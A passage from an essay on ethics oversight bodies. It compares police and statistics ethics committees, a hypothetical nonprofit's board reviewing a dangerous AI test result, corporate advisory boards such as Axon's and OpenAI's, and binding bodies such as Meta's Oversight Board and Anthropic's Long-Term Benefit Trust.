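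The papers should also explain what will happen after the decision. In *Ethical review to support Responsible Artificial Intelligence (AI) in policing* (2024), Oswald, Paterson-Young and colleagues found that the data scientists who presented new tools to the West Midlands committee often had no control over how officers would use them. In 2021 the committee complained that it could hardly judge a model's ethics without knowing how it would be used. The nonprofit's security tester may likewise not know what the press officer will tell journalists, so both should attend the hearing.

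Members may also need help interpreting statistics. One West Midlands model predicted which offenders would move on to more harmful crimes. In an evaluation covering September 2021 to April 2022, 92% of its classifications were correct, but only 38% of the people it flagged as future high-harm offenders were flagged correctly. The 38% figure was lower than in the first tests, yet Oswald and colleagues found no record that the committee had commented on the drop. At the invented nonprofit, a report that the AI model's attack worked in 12 of 20 attempts would mean little unless members knew how often an attacker succeeds without the model.

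The West Midlands committee recruited statisticians and data scientists after early attempts to explain the technical material to other members failed. The recruits helped, but one member then felt no need to understand some of the material. The nonprofit's board could reduce its dependence on one specialist by asking a second specialist from outside the board to check the result. The outside specialist should have no ties to the funder or its rivals, and should examine the prompts on the nonprofit's own computers.

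The charter should give the secretary direct access to the test register, relevant contracts and complaints, and let members question any employee without a manager present. If the chief executive refuses a request, the refusal should go to the governing board in writing. Members would sign a confidentiality agreement, as members of the National Statistician's committee do.

Employees also need a confidential way to report that someone is hiding a result. In a staff of 12, perhaps only three people worked on the test, so requesting that test's file could expose the person who reported it. The chair could instead ask for every result from the past three months. Reports should go to an address outside the nonprofit's email system, and the governing board should forbid retaliation, since the ethics oversight board does not employ the staff. Any confidentiality agreement with the funder should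 allow these reports. A report may be mistaken, so the ethics board should treat it as a reason to examine the records, not as proof.

### The hearing, the vote and the deadline

At a hearing, members can question claims that seemed convincing in writing. In March 2026, the National Statistician's committee discussed a plan to send text message reminders in a census test covering 220,000 households. Members asked about vulnerable people who might keep a phone hidden, according to the UK Statistics Authority's *National Statistician's Data Ethics Advisory Committee minutes* (2026). The researchers answered that the official data they planned to use was unlikely to include those numbers.

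A hearing also needs enough time. *West Midlands Data Ethics Panel* (2025), the West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner's agenda for a meeting that March, allows 45 minutes for each of three cases and then 15 minutes for all the recommendations, or five minutes each. The nonprofit's board might reserve two hours for the cyberattack result. The developer could correct factual errors in writing, but should send its comments to the secretary rather than through the chief executive who negotiates its grant.

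The National Statistician's committee gives its advice by consensus, which encourages members to look for a solution they can all accept but may hide how divided they were. A vote gives the directors more information, but it needs a quorum that insiders cannot fill by themselves. NHS England's data advisory group, for example, requires a quorum of five members, at least three of them independent (NHS England, 2026).

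Suppose the nonprofit's AI security expert has a conflict of interest, so a substitute takes their place. The board votes five to two to publish a summary now and withhold the prompts for 90 days. The two dissenters also want to withhold the model's name.

Without a deadline, the board could block publication by never deciding. But if the 30 days began at referral, managers could leave the board little or no time by sending the papers late. If they began only when the papers were complete, a chief executive who wanted to suppress the result could prevent them from starting by holding back one document. The board should be free to start the 30 days on day 7 with whatever it has, and list the missing documents in its decision.

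### Reasons, response and appeal

The West Midlands committee chooses from six standard recommendations. It can advise the police to approve a project, approve it with minor or major changes, or reject it. It can also ask for more information, or advise on whether to continue with something already in use. Police data scientists told the evaluators that the recommendations lacked explanations, and the scientists occasionally misunderstood which problem the committee was worried about. Oswald and colleagues suggest adding a short rationale and letting the presenters rejoin the meeting to discuss the recommendations.

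The nonprofit's board should record the facts it relied on, the conditions it set, the vote, and any dissent or recusals. The chief executive should then accept or reject each recommendation in a signed response before the nonprofit publishes the result. If nobody has to respond, the board may never learn whether anyone followed its advice.

Without a clear response, advice can also carry too much weight. One police interviewee complained that finished tools were sitting unused because people were waiting for the committee's permission, which it had no power to give. A signed response would show that the police made the decision and were responsible for it.

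An appeal is useful when the board has relied on a mistake. The West Midlands committee objected to a national project to predict serious violence because the tool's stated accuracy was only 54%. The developers later found a coding error, and the true figure was much lower. The project did not go ahead, partly because of the committee's concerns. That error made the tool look better than it was, but an error in the other direction could have led the committee to reject a good tool.

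The nonprofit's chief executive or the developer should be able to appeal on grounds of a factual error, new evidence or an undeclared conflict of interest. An ethicist from another organisation could decide within a week whether the board must reconsider. Disagreement alone should not be a ground for appeal, since the directors can already reject the recommendation.

On day 90, the board would check whether the developer had fixed the fault and whether the nonprofit had kept to the conditions. In the West Midlands, projects were often not brought back to the committee after the police had started using them, and in 2024 the committee recommended setting a date for an update on each one. The National Statistician's committee has had more success with at least one project, a study of how COVID-19 affected different groups. The researchers brought it back four times between 2020 and 2022 as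 they extended their work.

### Emergencies and confidential material

If someone posts the attack prompts online, the nonprofit cannot wait two weeks for a hearing. The chief executive should be able to warn hospitals and other likely targets at once, and should tell the chair within 24 hours. The chair and two other members could approve further urgent steps by telephone. These steps should be limited to issuing warnings, securing data and withholding material, because an emergency is a poor time to release something dangerous. They should lapse after 14 days unless the full board confirms them, so that a chief executive cannot avoid review by calling every awkward case an emergency.

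The National Statistician's committee met on April 1, 2020, and again on April 21 to consider a national COVID-19 infection survey, according to the UK Statistics Authority's *Meeting agendas, papers and minutes*. It can also review proposals by correspondence if at least four members reply, and it publishes a minute afterwards. In March 2026, however, members reported that fewer of them had responded since these reviews moved from email to an online platform. They thought the lack of automatic alerts might be one reason. In an emergency, the secretary should telephone members.

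Publishing decisions lets outsiders see whether the board is doing its job, but the papers may contain material that should stay secret. The West Midlands committee once published a presentation about a voice recognition project that the police had marked as sensitive, and a press story followed. The committee then agreed to set up a process to check papers before publication and to tell presenters to submit them in a publishable form.

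The invented nonprofit could put the prompts, private information about donors and the names of employees who made reports in a confidential annex. It might also withhold the model's name until the developer had fixed the fault. It should still disclose that the case exists and publish the vote, the recusals and the chief executive's response, with dangerous details removed. The chair and the outside expert should decide what goes in the annex, because managers might classify an embarrassing fact as dangerous. The board should review the annex at each later check.

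### The record of the two British committees

The West Midlands committee had met 20 times by July 2024 and had published minutes for all but the latest meeting. Nobody appears to have published a complete count of its recommendations or their outcomes, but some outcomes are known. The police changed the model that predicted high-harm offending by removing records of searches that had found nothing. The West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner's *West Midlands Police Data, Technology and Operational Ethics Panel Annual Report 2024/25* credits the committee with changes to a chatbot that answers calls to the police's non-emergency number. The chatbot now tells callers that they are not talking to a person and lets them bypass it to reach one. The committee also asked to see a stalking-prediction model again after further development.

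Oswald and colleagues concluded that the committee influences police projects, but outsiders cannot easily tell how much. The evaluation relied on documents, a limited inspection of the tools and 26 interviews. Ten interviewees were committee members, and ten were community representatives who had no part in its work. Oswald chairs the committee and Paterson-Young is a member, although Northumbria University's *Police use of AI more responsible with an independent data ethics advisory committee* reports that researchers other than Oswald conducted the interviews and analysis. The statements from police staff are more persuasive because the staff had less reason to praise the committee. One staff member could recall many recommendations that had led to action and none that had simply been ignored.

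After the evaluation, the commissioner's office revised the committee's terms and renamed it a panel. The annual report describes the new terms as strengthening the panel's independence, but the chief executive of the commissioner's office joined the same year.

The National Statistician's committee lists 120 items it considered between January 2016 and August 2023, 19 of them by correspondence. Some are updates or policy discussions, so the number of separate projects is lower. The list links to the minutes but gives no outcomes. In the committee's first annual self-review, members praised its clear roles and timely documents but wanted better papers and more members, according to the UK Statistics Authority's *National Statistician's Data Ethics Advisory Committee minutes* (2025). The published summary does not show whether the committee's advice changed any research.

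### What a board would cost

The invented nonprofit's board would cost an estimated $113,000 a year, or 3.8% of the $3 million budget. Seven members who each spend ten hours on each of six meetings would work 420 hours a year, which comes to $63,000 at $150 an hour. A part-time secretary would add $50,000. The estimate leaves out outside experts, legal advice, insurance and the time staff spend preparing papers.

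The secretary accounts for 44% of the cost, but someone has to keep the register, sort the cases and check whether managers did what they promised. In 2023 the chair of the West Midlands committee said that it needed more secretarial support to achieve its ambitions (West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner, *Ethics Committee minutes and advice*, 2023). Holding fewer meetings or paying members less would do less damage than cutting secretarial support.

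| Arrangement | Estimated cost per year | Share of budget |
|---|---|---|
| Own board, six meetings | $113,000 | 3.8% |
| Own board, four meetings | $92,000 | 3.1% |
| Own board, six meetings, members paid $500 per meeting | $71,000 | 2.4% |
| Board shared equally by four nonprofits, with twice the members' hours | $44,000 | 1.5% |
| Hired panel, six cases, four experts for ten hours each | $36,000 | 1.2% |

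### Shared and hired boards

Public bodies already share ethics committees. In Essex, the police, the county council and a university set up a joint data centre whose ethics committee is open to any public service organisation in the county, according to the Essex Centre for Data Analytics' *Data Ethics Committee*. New Zealand's government agencies share one expert group. In June 2026 it discussed connected vehicles with the national transport agency, and one member withdrew because of a potential conflict of interest, according to data.govt.nz's *Meeting summaries (2026)*.

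Nonprofits that collect data about AI appear to have no shared board. Such a board would see more cases than a board for a single nonprofit, and no one nonprofit could easily threaten its funding. But its members would know less about each organisation, and the nonprofits might hesitate to show dangerous results to a board they shared with competitors for grants. If one AI company funded several of the nonprofits, it could also gain influence over the board.

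A nonprofit could instead hire experts for each case. Northeastern University launched an on-demand AI Ethics Advisory Board in July 2022 with 44 experts, who were to meet twice a year. The board assigns a small team to each request, and the client pays a consulting fee (Kelly, 2022, *AI Ethics Advisory Board Offers Guidance on How to Develop and Deploy AI Responsibly*). The chairs can refuse a request over a conflict of interest or ethical concerns. Clients can ignore the advice, but the board may publicise its recommendations if the technology is risky (TechTarget, *New AI ethics advisory board will deal with challenges*).

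The board still appears to be operating. Northeastern advertised it in a 2025 brochure, and the board's web page still offered its services in June 2026. But the university does not seem to have published any of the board's cases, so outsiders cannot tell how many it has handled or whether clients followed its advice.

Cansu Canca, co-chair of Northeastern University's AI Ethics Advisory Board, said at its launch that it was "not a review board or a compliance board" (*Northeastern launches AI Ethics Advisory Board to help chart a responsible future*). The invented nonprofit could use a panel like this to check the cyberattack result or advise on how to publish it. But the panel would be a poor substitute for a standing board, because the chief executive would decide when to hire it and could choose not to ask about a result that might upset the funder.

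## Advisory boards at technology companies

Technology companies have used outside ethics advisers for years, usually on terms that let the company choose what to ask and ignore the answer. Advisers can still provide expertise that the company lacks. For example, a company that builds a chatbot may employ nobody who has treated a suicidal teenager. Advisers can also question assumptions that staff may share about the product, and raise objections months before the public does, when the product is easier to change. Well-known advisers also improve the company's reputation, and critics suspect that this is often the main reason for appointing them.

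These boards usually advise on products and strategy. Suppose a distressed fifteen-year-old talks to a chatbot every night. An IRB would get involved only if researchers wanted to study the teenager. The invented nonprofit's ethics oversight board would consider whether the nonprofit may accept the chats as a donation. The company might ask its own advisers whether the chatbot should end long conversations, alert a parent, or be available to teenagers at all. The decision about teenagers' access affects millions of people and perhaps a large part of the company's income, and the advisers have no equivalent of the Common Rule's criteria to apply.

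### Google's council and DeepMind Health's reviewers

Google announced its Advanced Technology External Advisory Council on March 26, 2019. *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (Walker, 2019) lists eight members, including the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, the philosopher Luciano Floridi and the former diplomat William Burns. They were to meet four times that year and advise on difficult questions under Google's AI principles, such as facial recognition and fairness in machine learning. Google planned to publish a report on their discussions.

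Google closed its AI ethics council on April 4, 2019, nine days after announcing it. Within a week of the announcement, one person had declined an invitation to join and Google's staff were petitioning against another, according to Bloomberg's *Google Scraps New AI Ethics Council After Outcry*. The petition asked Google to remove Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. Becker's Hospital Review's *Google pulls plug on AI, tech advisory board* reports that thousands of employees circulated it on April 1, citing James's comments about transgender people and immigration. The choice of Dyan Gibbens, who ran a drone company, also revived concerns about military uses of AI, according to Inquirer's *Google disbands artificial intelligence ethics board* (2019).

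There is a reasonable case for including a conservative on a council that advises a company with billions of users. But Google presented all eight members as a finished list, so it learned how strongly its staff objected only after the dispute became public. Employees had no formal role but influenced the council more than its members did. The council never gave any advice, so nobody knows whether Google would have followed it.

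In July 2016, DeepMind, a London AI company that Google had bought in 2014, appointed nine independent reviewers for its health division. The division was developing Streams, an app that alerts hospital staff to acute kidney injury, and the Royal Free hospital trust in London had supplied it with the records of about 1.6 million patients. Julian Huppert, a former member of Parliament, chaired the panel, which included the editor of *The Lancet*, a medical journal. The reviewers could question staff, commission outside audits and publish an annual report.

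The panel started too late to advise on the most controversial decision, because the hospital trust had begun sending the records in 2015. In July 2017, the UK's data protection regulator ruled that the trust had broken the law in how it shared them. The reviewers published their first report the same week. In their second, in June 2018, they pressed DeepMind to explain how it would make money from health care and how independent it would remain from Google's parent company, Alphabet. Five months later, DeepMind announced that the Streams team would move to Google, a decision in which the reviewers had no say, and the panel ended. DeepMind said that the panel had been designed for a British business and was unlikely to suit a global one.

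### Axon's AI ethics board

Axon, which makes Tasers and is the main US supplier of police body cameras, set up an AI ethics board in 2018. Its members were mostly experts in technology, policing and privacy. The board could only advise the company, but it published reports, including one on facial recognition in June 2019 and one on licence plate readers that October.

Axon's ethics board concluded in 2019 that facial recognition was too flawed and biased to use ethically on body cameras, according to Biometric Update, and Axon agreed not to use it there. Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith (2025), writes in *Exploring the future of responsible facial recognition on body-worn cameras* that police agencies wanted the technology, so the decision probably cost the company sales.

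In the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), members also credited the board with Axon's withdrawal of a tool for collecting data from social media and its support for laws on licence plate readers. They said Axon set up a group of community leaders to comment on its products because the board had insisted that communities, not the police, were the company's ultimate customers. The members had an interest in showing that their work had mattered, but they had little reason to flatter Axon while resigning from its board.

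The dispute that ended Axon's relationship with its ethics board began when the company proposed a small trial of drones armed with Tasers. Police would use a drone only when it might spare an officer from firing a gun. In spring 2022, the board voted eight to four against the trial. It also specified the controls it would want if Axon went ahead anyway, and began work on a public report.

On June 2, nine days after a gunman killed 21 people at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Smith announced a much larger plan to station the drones in schools and other public places and connect them to surveillance cameras. Fortune (2022) reports that the drone could ram an attacker if the Taser failed to stop them. The board's chair, Barry Friedman, told The Markup (2023) that Axon's operating principles required it to consult the board first, and that he had begged Smith to do so.

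Nine of the 12 members resigned on June 6. At least one of them must have supported the earlier trial, since only eight had voted against it. The members objected to the surveillance and doubted that the drones could stop mass shootings. They also stressed that Axon had broken its promise to consult them.

Axon halted its Taser drone project as nine members of its ethics board resigned, according to MPR News' *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign* (2022). Smith had defended the announcement as a contribution to public debate. In Fronteras Desk's article of the same title, Friedman replied that Axon could not have produced such a drone for a couple of years, so it had time to ask the board. Smith regretted that members had left before Axon could address their technical questions.

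### OpenAI's Expert Council on Well-Being and AI

OpenAI introduced its Expert Council on Well-Being and AI on October 14, 2025. Digital Watch's *OpenAI forms Expert Council to guide well-being in AI* names the eight original members, who came from fields such as psychology, psychiatry and human-computer interaction. According to OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025), their task is to advise the company and help it define healthy use of AI for people of all ages. They would have regular check-ins and recurring meetings with staff. OpenAI had written in an earlier announcement that the council would advise on products, research and policy, but that the company "remains accountable" for its choices.

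OpenAI reports that it used some of the experts' advice before it formally created the council. Individual members helped it decide which parental controls to build first and how to notify parents when a teenager seems to be in distress. Their comments also made the wording of the notifications more caring.

Within hours of the council's introduction, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced on X that ChatGPT would allow erotic content for adults. Altman had not warned employees, according to The Decoder, and the timing caused frustration among them.

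The council unanimously advised caution, according to Wall Street Journal reporting summarised in Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*. Members warned that users could become emotionally dependent on ChatGPT and that minors would almost certainly find a way to access adult mode. One member, referring to people who had taken their own lives after becoming attached to ChatGPT, said that OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach". OpenAI kept working on the feature but planned to allow only text at first.

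The warning about minors was well founded. At one point, OpenAI's system for estimating age mistook about 12% of underage users for adults, which would have given them access.

In March 2026, OpenAI postponed the feature indefinitely. It said it wanted to work on other products first, and that internal concerns and technical problems had also played a part. It intended to release the feature eventually. The feature still had no launch date in September, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026).

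The result so far is close to what the council wanted, but it's hard to tell how much the council contributed. The "internal concerns" may have included its warning, or the 12% error rate may have been enough on its own. OpenAI does not appear to have published the council's advice, and the public learned of the warning from journalists.

### The mathematicians' advisory group

In September 2026, OpenAI sought advice on how to release a large number of mathematical results at once. According to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, a model that the company had begun training on August 28 had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and more than 100 other long-standing problems.

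OpenAI approached several mathematicians about an external advisory board. With OpenAI's agreement, they instead formed an independent group, AGMAI, and invited others to join. The group has nine members, including Timothy Gowers and Edward Witten, and offers advice to any AI company whose models are likely to affect mathematics. Members take no payment, publish their recommendations and have no power over any company's decisions, according to AGMAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*. The Institute for Advanced Study, a research centre in Princeton, provides technical support. Hairer (2026) writes in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI* that, apart from confidentiality requirements, members have signed nothing that limits what they may say in public.

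AGMAI asked mathematicians for their views and received more than 600 replies. It published its recommendations on September 29 in *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026). A week later, OpenAI released its results and said in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that it had drawn on the group's advice. OpenAI followed some recommendations much more closely than others.

| The group's recommendation | What OpenAI did |
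|---|---|
| Stop testing advanced problems on models that other researchers cannot use | Said it was important to continue |
| Put the papers in a scholarly repository that no AI company controls | Used its own GitHub page while it looked for an alternative |
| Publish at least a summary of the model's reasoning for every result | Published 10 summaries |
| Have a computer check the proofs as far as possible | Supplied checkable versions of many proofs and promised more |
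| Disclose how many comparable problems the model failed to solve | Published statistics on the problems it had attempted |
| Let existing nonprofits decide which efforts to explain the results receive money | Promised to fund workshops and conferences, with details to follow |

The Association for Human Mathematics (AHM, 2026), which campaigns against this use of AI, called the release of more than 700 files "a demonstration of power". It also accused OpenAI of claiming legitimacy from the advisory group while ignoring the group's central premise. That accusation is partly fair, since the group's document opens with a request to stop the tests. But the group expected that companies might continue, and wrote the rest of its advice for that case.

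Outsiders can have this argument because both the advice and the response are public. Nobody can make a similar comparison for OpenAI's well-being council.

### Other outside advisers and internal committees

Many company bodies with similar names consist of employees. Microsoft's Aether (AI, Ethics and Effects in Engineering and Research) committee advises the company's leaders on AI. At Google DeepMind, the Responsibility and Safety Council recommends whether to continue developing or releasing a model, and a separate council considers extreme risks from future systems.

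Employees on an internal ethics committee can see a product while engineers are still designing it and check the next day whether anyone followed their advice, which outside experts who meet a few times a year cannot do. Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft executive who helped lead Aether, the company's internal AI ethics committee, said in 2018 that Microsoft had given up significant sales because of the committee's recommendations. He did not name the customers, so outsiders could not check this. A disadvantage of internal committees is that their members work for the people they may need to oppose.

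As of late 2026, neither Microsoft nor Google DeepMind appears to have a standing outside board for AI ethics. Anthropic set up two outside councils in 2025, one on the economic effects of AI and one on national security and the public sector. These councils can supply expertise that engineers lack, but neither has a broad mandate to review the ethics of Anthropic's products. The company also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose its directors but is not an advisory body.

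Outside advisers to a technology company can quickly become part of it. In 2024, Meta appointed four technology executives and investors to advise on its AI products and strategy. By the end of 2025, two had joined its board of directors and a third had become a Meta executive. These moves may have been good for the business, but advisers who hope for a job at the company have a reason to agree with it.

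### Whether the boards are mainly publicity

*AI Needs Accountability. We Can’t Rely on Companies and Governments Alone*, written for Just Security by a founding member of Meta's Oversight Board, argues that a company should not choose its own overseers and that their decisions must have real consequences. It gives the example of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which does not publish its decisions and did not prevent the company from adding mental health features that some former employees had warned about. The writer belongs to a board with binding power over some decisions, and readers may want to allow for that. Still, the criticism of private advice applies well to OpenAI's well-being council, because OpenAI publicised the experts' names but not their objections.

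Even people who agree to advise a company may expect it to exploit them. Hairer expected AI companies to use the mathematicians' statements for publicity, and knew that the companies could ignore the advice. Hairer joined anyway, mainly because mathematicians who refused to explain how to release results properly could hardly complain when companies did it badly, and because refusing would have let OpenAI portray them as out of touch. Another mathematician, replying to Hairer's post, doubted that the companies' problem was a lack of advice, since they could easily have hired academics to help them meet academic standards.

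Advisory boards are better judged by whether their advice ever led a company to give up something it wanted than by the company's motives, since a company that wants good publicity may still act on good advice. Axon's decision on facial recognition comes closest to meeting this test, because its customers were asking for the product. But criticism from civil liberties groups and a wider debate about racial injustice also helped push Axon and large technology companies to pause sales of facial recognition to police, according to an Associated Press report in Sentinel Colorado. Motorola Solutions, Axon's closest competitor, has also held back from similar uses. Axon's board may have led the company to its decision sooner than it would otherwise have reached it.

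In most of the other successes, advisers influenced how a company did something it had already decided to do. OpenAI took advice on the wording of the alerts in its parental controls and on what to include in the mathematics it planned to publish. When advisers opposed a project altogether, as they did with the armed drones and the erotic content, the chief executive announced it or the company kept working on it. Both projects later stopped, but it is unclear whether the advice was the reason in either case.

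These cases are a poor sample because a board attracts attention when it collapses or when the company wants to advertise the board's success. If an adviser privately persuades an executive to drop a bad idea, neither has much reason to tell anyone. Private advice may therefore work more often than it appears to from the public record, but a company that wants credit for it should publish enough for others to check.

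### What members achieve by resigning

When the Axon members resigned, the company halted the drone project and newspapers around the country reported why. The effect of the resignations is hard to separate from that of the public criticism that had begun days earlier. But the resignations gave the criticism more authority, because the members, unlike most outsiders, had seen the company's plans and voted on an earlier version.

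The members who left Axon's board lost access that they had used to inform legislators and the public. Their statement said the board had given them an unparalleled view of what makers of police technology were thinking about producing. After leaving, they could comment only on what Axon chose to announce. The company remained interested in drones, and The Markup reports that it later bought a maker of military drones.

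Axon also returned to facial recognition. In December 2025, it and the police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing body cameras that could recognise about 7,000 people on two watch lists. About 50 officers wore the cameras, but they would not learn of any matches during the trial, and staff would analyse the results afterwards. Smith described the test as early field research, not a product launch, and argued that the technology had become much more accurate.

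Friedman, by then a former chair, told the Associated Press that Axon should disclose its evaluations and show that the technology had improved since 2019. A sitting chair could have asked for this evidence before the trial and published a report if Axon refused. Axon has since created another outside group, the Ethics and Equity Advisory Council, but its members face the same difficulty if the company does not consult them.

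Threatening to resign can be more useful than resigning, because members keep their access and can repeat the threat. But the threat works only if the chief executive believes it and fears the consequences. At Axon, Smith went ahead with his announcement despite the members' pleas. Either he did not expect so many of them to leave, or he thought the announcement was worth losing them.

Resigning from an advisory board makes the most sense when the company has stopped consulting its advisers, as Axon had. By then, members have lost most of their influence, but the company still benefits from their names. Members who have only lost an argument can usually do more by publishing a dissent and staying to see what happens, if their terms allow it.

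A member who leaves quietly achieves much less. By June 2026, OpenAI's page about its well-being council listed only six of the original eight members, with no explanation. The other two may have left for reasons unrelated to the council's advice, such as a new job, but outsiders cannot tell. The invented nonprofit could avoid this uncertainty by announcing every departure from its ethics oversight board within a week and letting the member add their own statement, with confidential details removed.

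## Company oversight bodies with binding powers

Some technology companies have given an oversight body binding powers, unlike Axon and Google, which could ignore their advisory boards. Meta's Oversight Board can order the company to restore or remove a post. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can choose most of the company's directors. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can stop the release of an AI model. Of the three, only Meta's board closely resembles an ethics oversight board, because the Trust acts as a special kind of shareholder and the committee consists of OpenAI directors.

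### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta set up the Oversight Board after several crises over how it handled content on its platforms, and published the board's charter in 2019. The charter commits Meta to carry out the board's rulings unless doing so would be illegal, but no law requires Meta to obey the board.

Meta chose the first co-chairs and worked with them to pick the other founding members. The board now selects its own new members, and the trustees of a separate trust formally appoint them. The trustees can remove a member for breaking the code of conduct, but not for the member's decisions on cases. Meta appointed the trustees, so it still has some influence, though much less than a chief executive who picks advisers personally.

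If Meta deletes a user's photograph of a protest and the user loses an appeal within the company, the user can ask the Oversight Board to take the case. The board accepts only a few of these requests, along with difficult cases that Meta refers. Its members assess the deletion against Meta's published rules and international human rights law, and publish a decision with reasons. If they rule for the user, Meta must restore the photograph.

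The board's decision about the photograph is binding, but the board can only recommend that Meta change the rule that led to the deletion. Meta can refuse the recommendation, but it has to respond publicly.

Meta must follow the board's decisions about individual posts, but it can still change the rules for billions of others without the board's approval. In January 2025, Meta announced that it would end its US fact-checking programme and loosen its rules on hateful speech. It did so without the board's input, according to Engadget's *Civil society groups urge Meta’s Oversight Board to resign in protest*. The Global Coalition for Tech Justice, which has more than 250 members, called on the whole board to resign.

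The board's members stayed, and in April 2025 the board criticised Meta for making the changes hastily. They had a better reason to stay than the advisers who left Axon, because by resigning they would have given up their power over individual posts. But staying also let Meta keep presenting itself as independently overseen just after it had shown how much it could change without the board.

Meta funds the board through an irrevocable trust, so it cannot take the money back after a ruling it dislikes. In *Meta Reaffirms Commitment to Oversight Board With Additional Funding*, the board's co-chair, Carozza, announced that Meta had committed enough money to keep the board going through 2028. Meta can decline to add more, however, and members who want the board to survive may become more cautious as 2028 approaches.

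The Oversight Board would depend less on Meta if it could also work for other companies. *Meta isn’t setting its Oversight Board free just yet* reports that Meta has not allowed this so far, and suggests that the company may not want people who know its procedures in detail to advise its competitors. That commercial concern is understandable, but the restriction means the board cannot choose whom it works for.

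Yoshino and Lemos (2026), two of the board's members, report in *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* that the board has issued more than 200 decisions and 300 recommendations. By the board's own count, Meta has adopted about 75% of the recommendations in whole or in part.

The 75% figure probably overstates the board's influence. It combines full and partial adoption, so it may include recommendations where Meta carried out only the easy half. It also gives a clearer appeal form the same weight as a new policy on elections. Meta might have made some of the changes anyway. The board has an interest in a high figure, since it wants to show that its advice matters.

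Outsiders could start checking the board's count of adopted recommendations with the tracker it publishes. They could draw a random sample of 50 recommendations and look for evidence that Meta adopted them. If they could confirm only 30 adoptions (60%), the 95% confidence interval would run from about 46% to 74%, and its upper end would be just below the board's figure. A small team could therefore detect a large exaggeration but not a slight one.

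The board can also be dissatisfied with the result despite a high adoption rate. In September 2026, after advising Meta on AI several times, it called the company's rules on AI deepfakes "consistently and fundamentally inadequate" (Bell, 2026). The next month, it published a statement from its co-chairs on protecting elections, prompted by Meta's handling of the "No Kings" Instagram account and of elections in Brazil (Oversight Board, 2026). Such statements can embarrass Meta but are not binding.

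### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects, and its stated public purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. This legal form lets directors put safety ahead of profit but gives them little reason to. Shareholders normally elect directors and can replace them with people who care more about profit.

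Anthropic explained in 2023 that its Long-Term Benefit Trust is a "purpose trust" under Delaware law, which means that it serves a stated aim instead of named people. The Trust holds a special share, Class T, with the right to elect and remove some of Anthropic's directors. According to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), the number of these directors was to increase gradually until the Trust elected a majority of the board.

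Anthropic's directors chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. In January 2026, the Trust appointed Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court (Anthropic, 2026).

Yoshino and Lemos criticise the one-year terms. Short terms are less dangerous here than on a board appointed by the chief executive, because Anthropic's managers cannot decline to renew a critic's term. But the other trustees can. If a simple majority is enough, three of five trustees could remove two dissenters within a year without giving a reason.

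The Trust has no authority over daily management. If Anthropic planned to release a model next week and the trustees thought it was too dangerous, they could advise the company to wait but could not forbid the release. They could replace the directors they elect with people who share their concern, and the new majority could then order the chief executive to stop, or appoint a new chief executive. This might work against a policy that continues for months, but it would probably take too long to stop a single release.

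Anthropic wrote in 2023 that it did not expect the Trust to intervene in day-to-day decisions or ordinary commercial strategy. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that the Trust still looks like a good body for corporate governance, but not for AI safety.

Even an oversight body with the power to elect most of a company's directors may lack a majority on the board if it leaves seats vacant. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the online forum LessWrong, describes the company's board as it was in early October 2026. The Trust could elect four of the seven directors, but one of its seats was vacant. That left three directors elected by the Trust and three elected by other shareholders, and the chief executive could break a tie. Until the Trust filled the vacancy, the company's management could have won a vote that split along these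 lines.

### Who can overrule the Trust after Anthropic's listing

The 2023 design let a supermajority of shareholders change the Trust without the trustees' consent. Anthropic called this a failsafe because the Trust was an experiment that might turn out badly. The required supermajority was to rise as the Trust gained power.

For years, outsiders could not find out exactly how this worked. In July 2026, Yoshino and Lemos complained that the Trust's governing agreement was not public and that few people understood how shareholders could override the Trust. The LessWrong post reported in October that the agreement was still unpublished and that Anthropic's certificate of incorporation contained no override rule, so any such rule was presumably in the agreement.

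This criticism is now partly out of date. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26 so the company can sell shares to the public, describes who votes on what and has sections on the company's governance and the risks of its structure. Mowshowitz reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the Trust. It is less clear whether the full text of the trust agreement is public, and a summary in a filing may leave out exceptions that would matter in a dispute.

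The filing sets out five classes of common stock, only one of which was for sale to the public (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*).

| Class | Holder | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| T | The Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors, but has no vote on general matters |
| F | A company that belongs to the seven founders | 50.1% of votes on general matters, including the election of the other directors |
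| E | Employees other than the founders | Only on certain limited matters |
| A | Public investors and others | One vote per share |
| N | Mainly business partners | None, except where the law requires it |

The founders' share keeps 50.1% of the votes however many shares Anthropic sells, so even an investor who bought every Class A share could not outvote the founders. The employees' "limited matters" presumably include overruling the Trust, which would explain why Anthropic gave employees a separate class of shares.

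Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, 2026. Anthropic (2026) reported that investors had bought 1.127 billion Class A shares at $83 each when the offering closed the next day. Vonk (2026) reports in *Anthropic goes public* that the final prospectus kept the five share classes. The Trust therefore elects most of the directors, the founders fill the other seats through their share, and the founders can overrule the Trust if enough employees support them. Mowshowitz adds that the Trust will run the company once enough founders have left.

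*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) observes that this arrangement may protect Anthropic's long-term research from investors who want faster returns, but that it concentrates power in a small group. Founders and employees may also care more about safety than a typical investor does. However, the Trust's directors are supposed to oversee their work, and employees who own shares would lose money if the directors halted a profitable product. The Trust is least likely to be overruled when the founders and employees disagree with each other.

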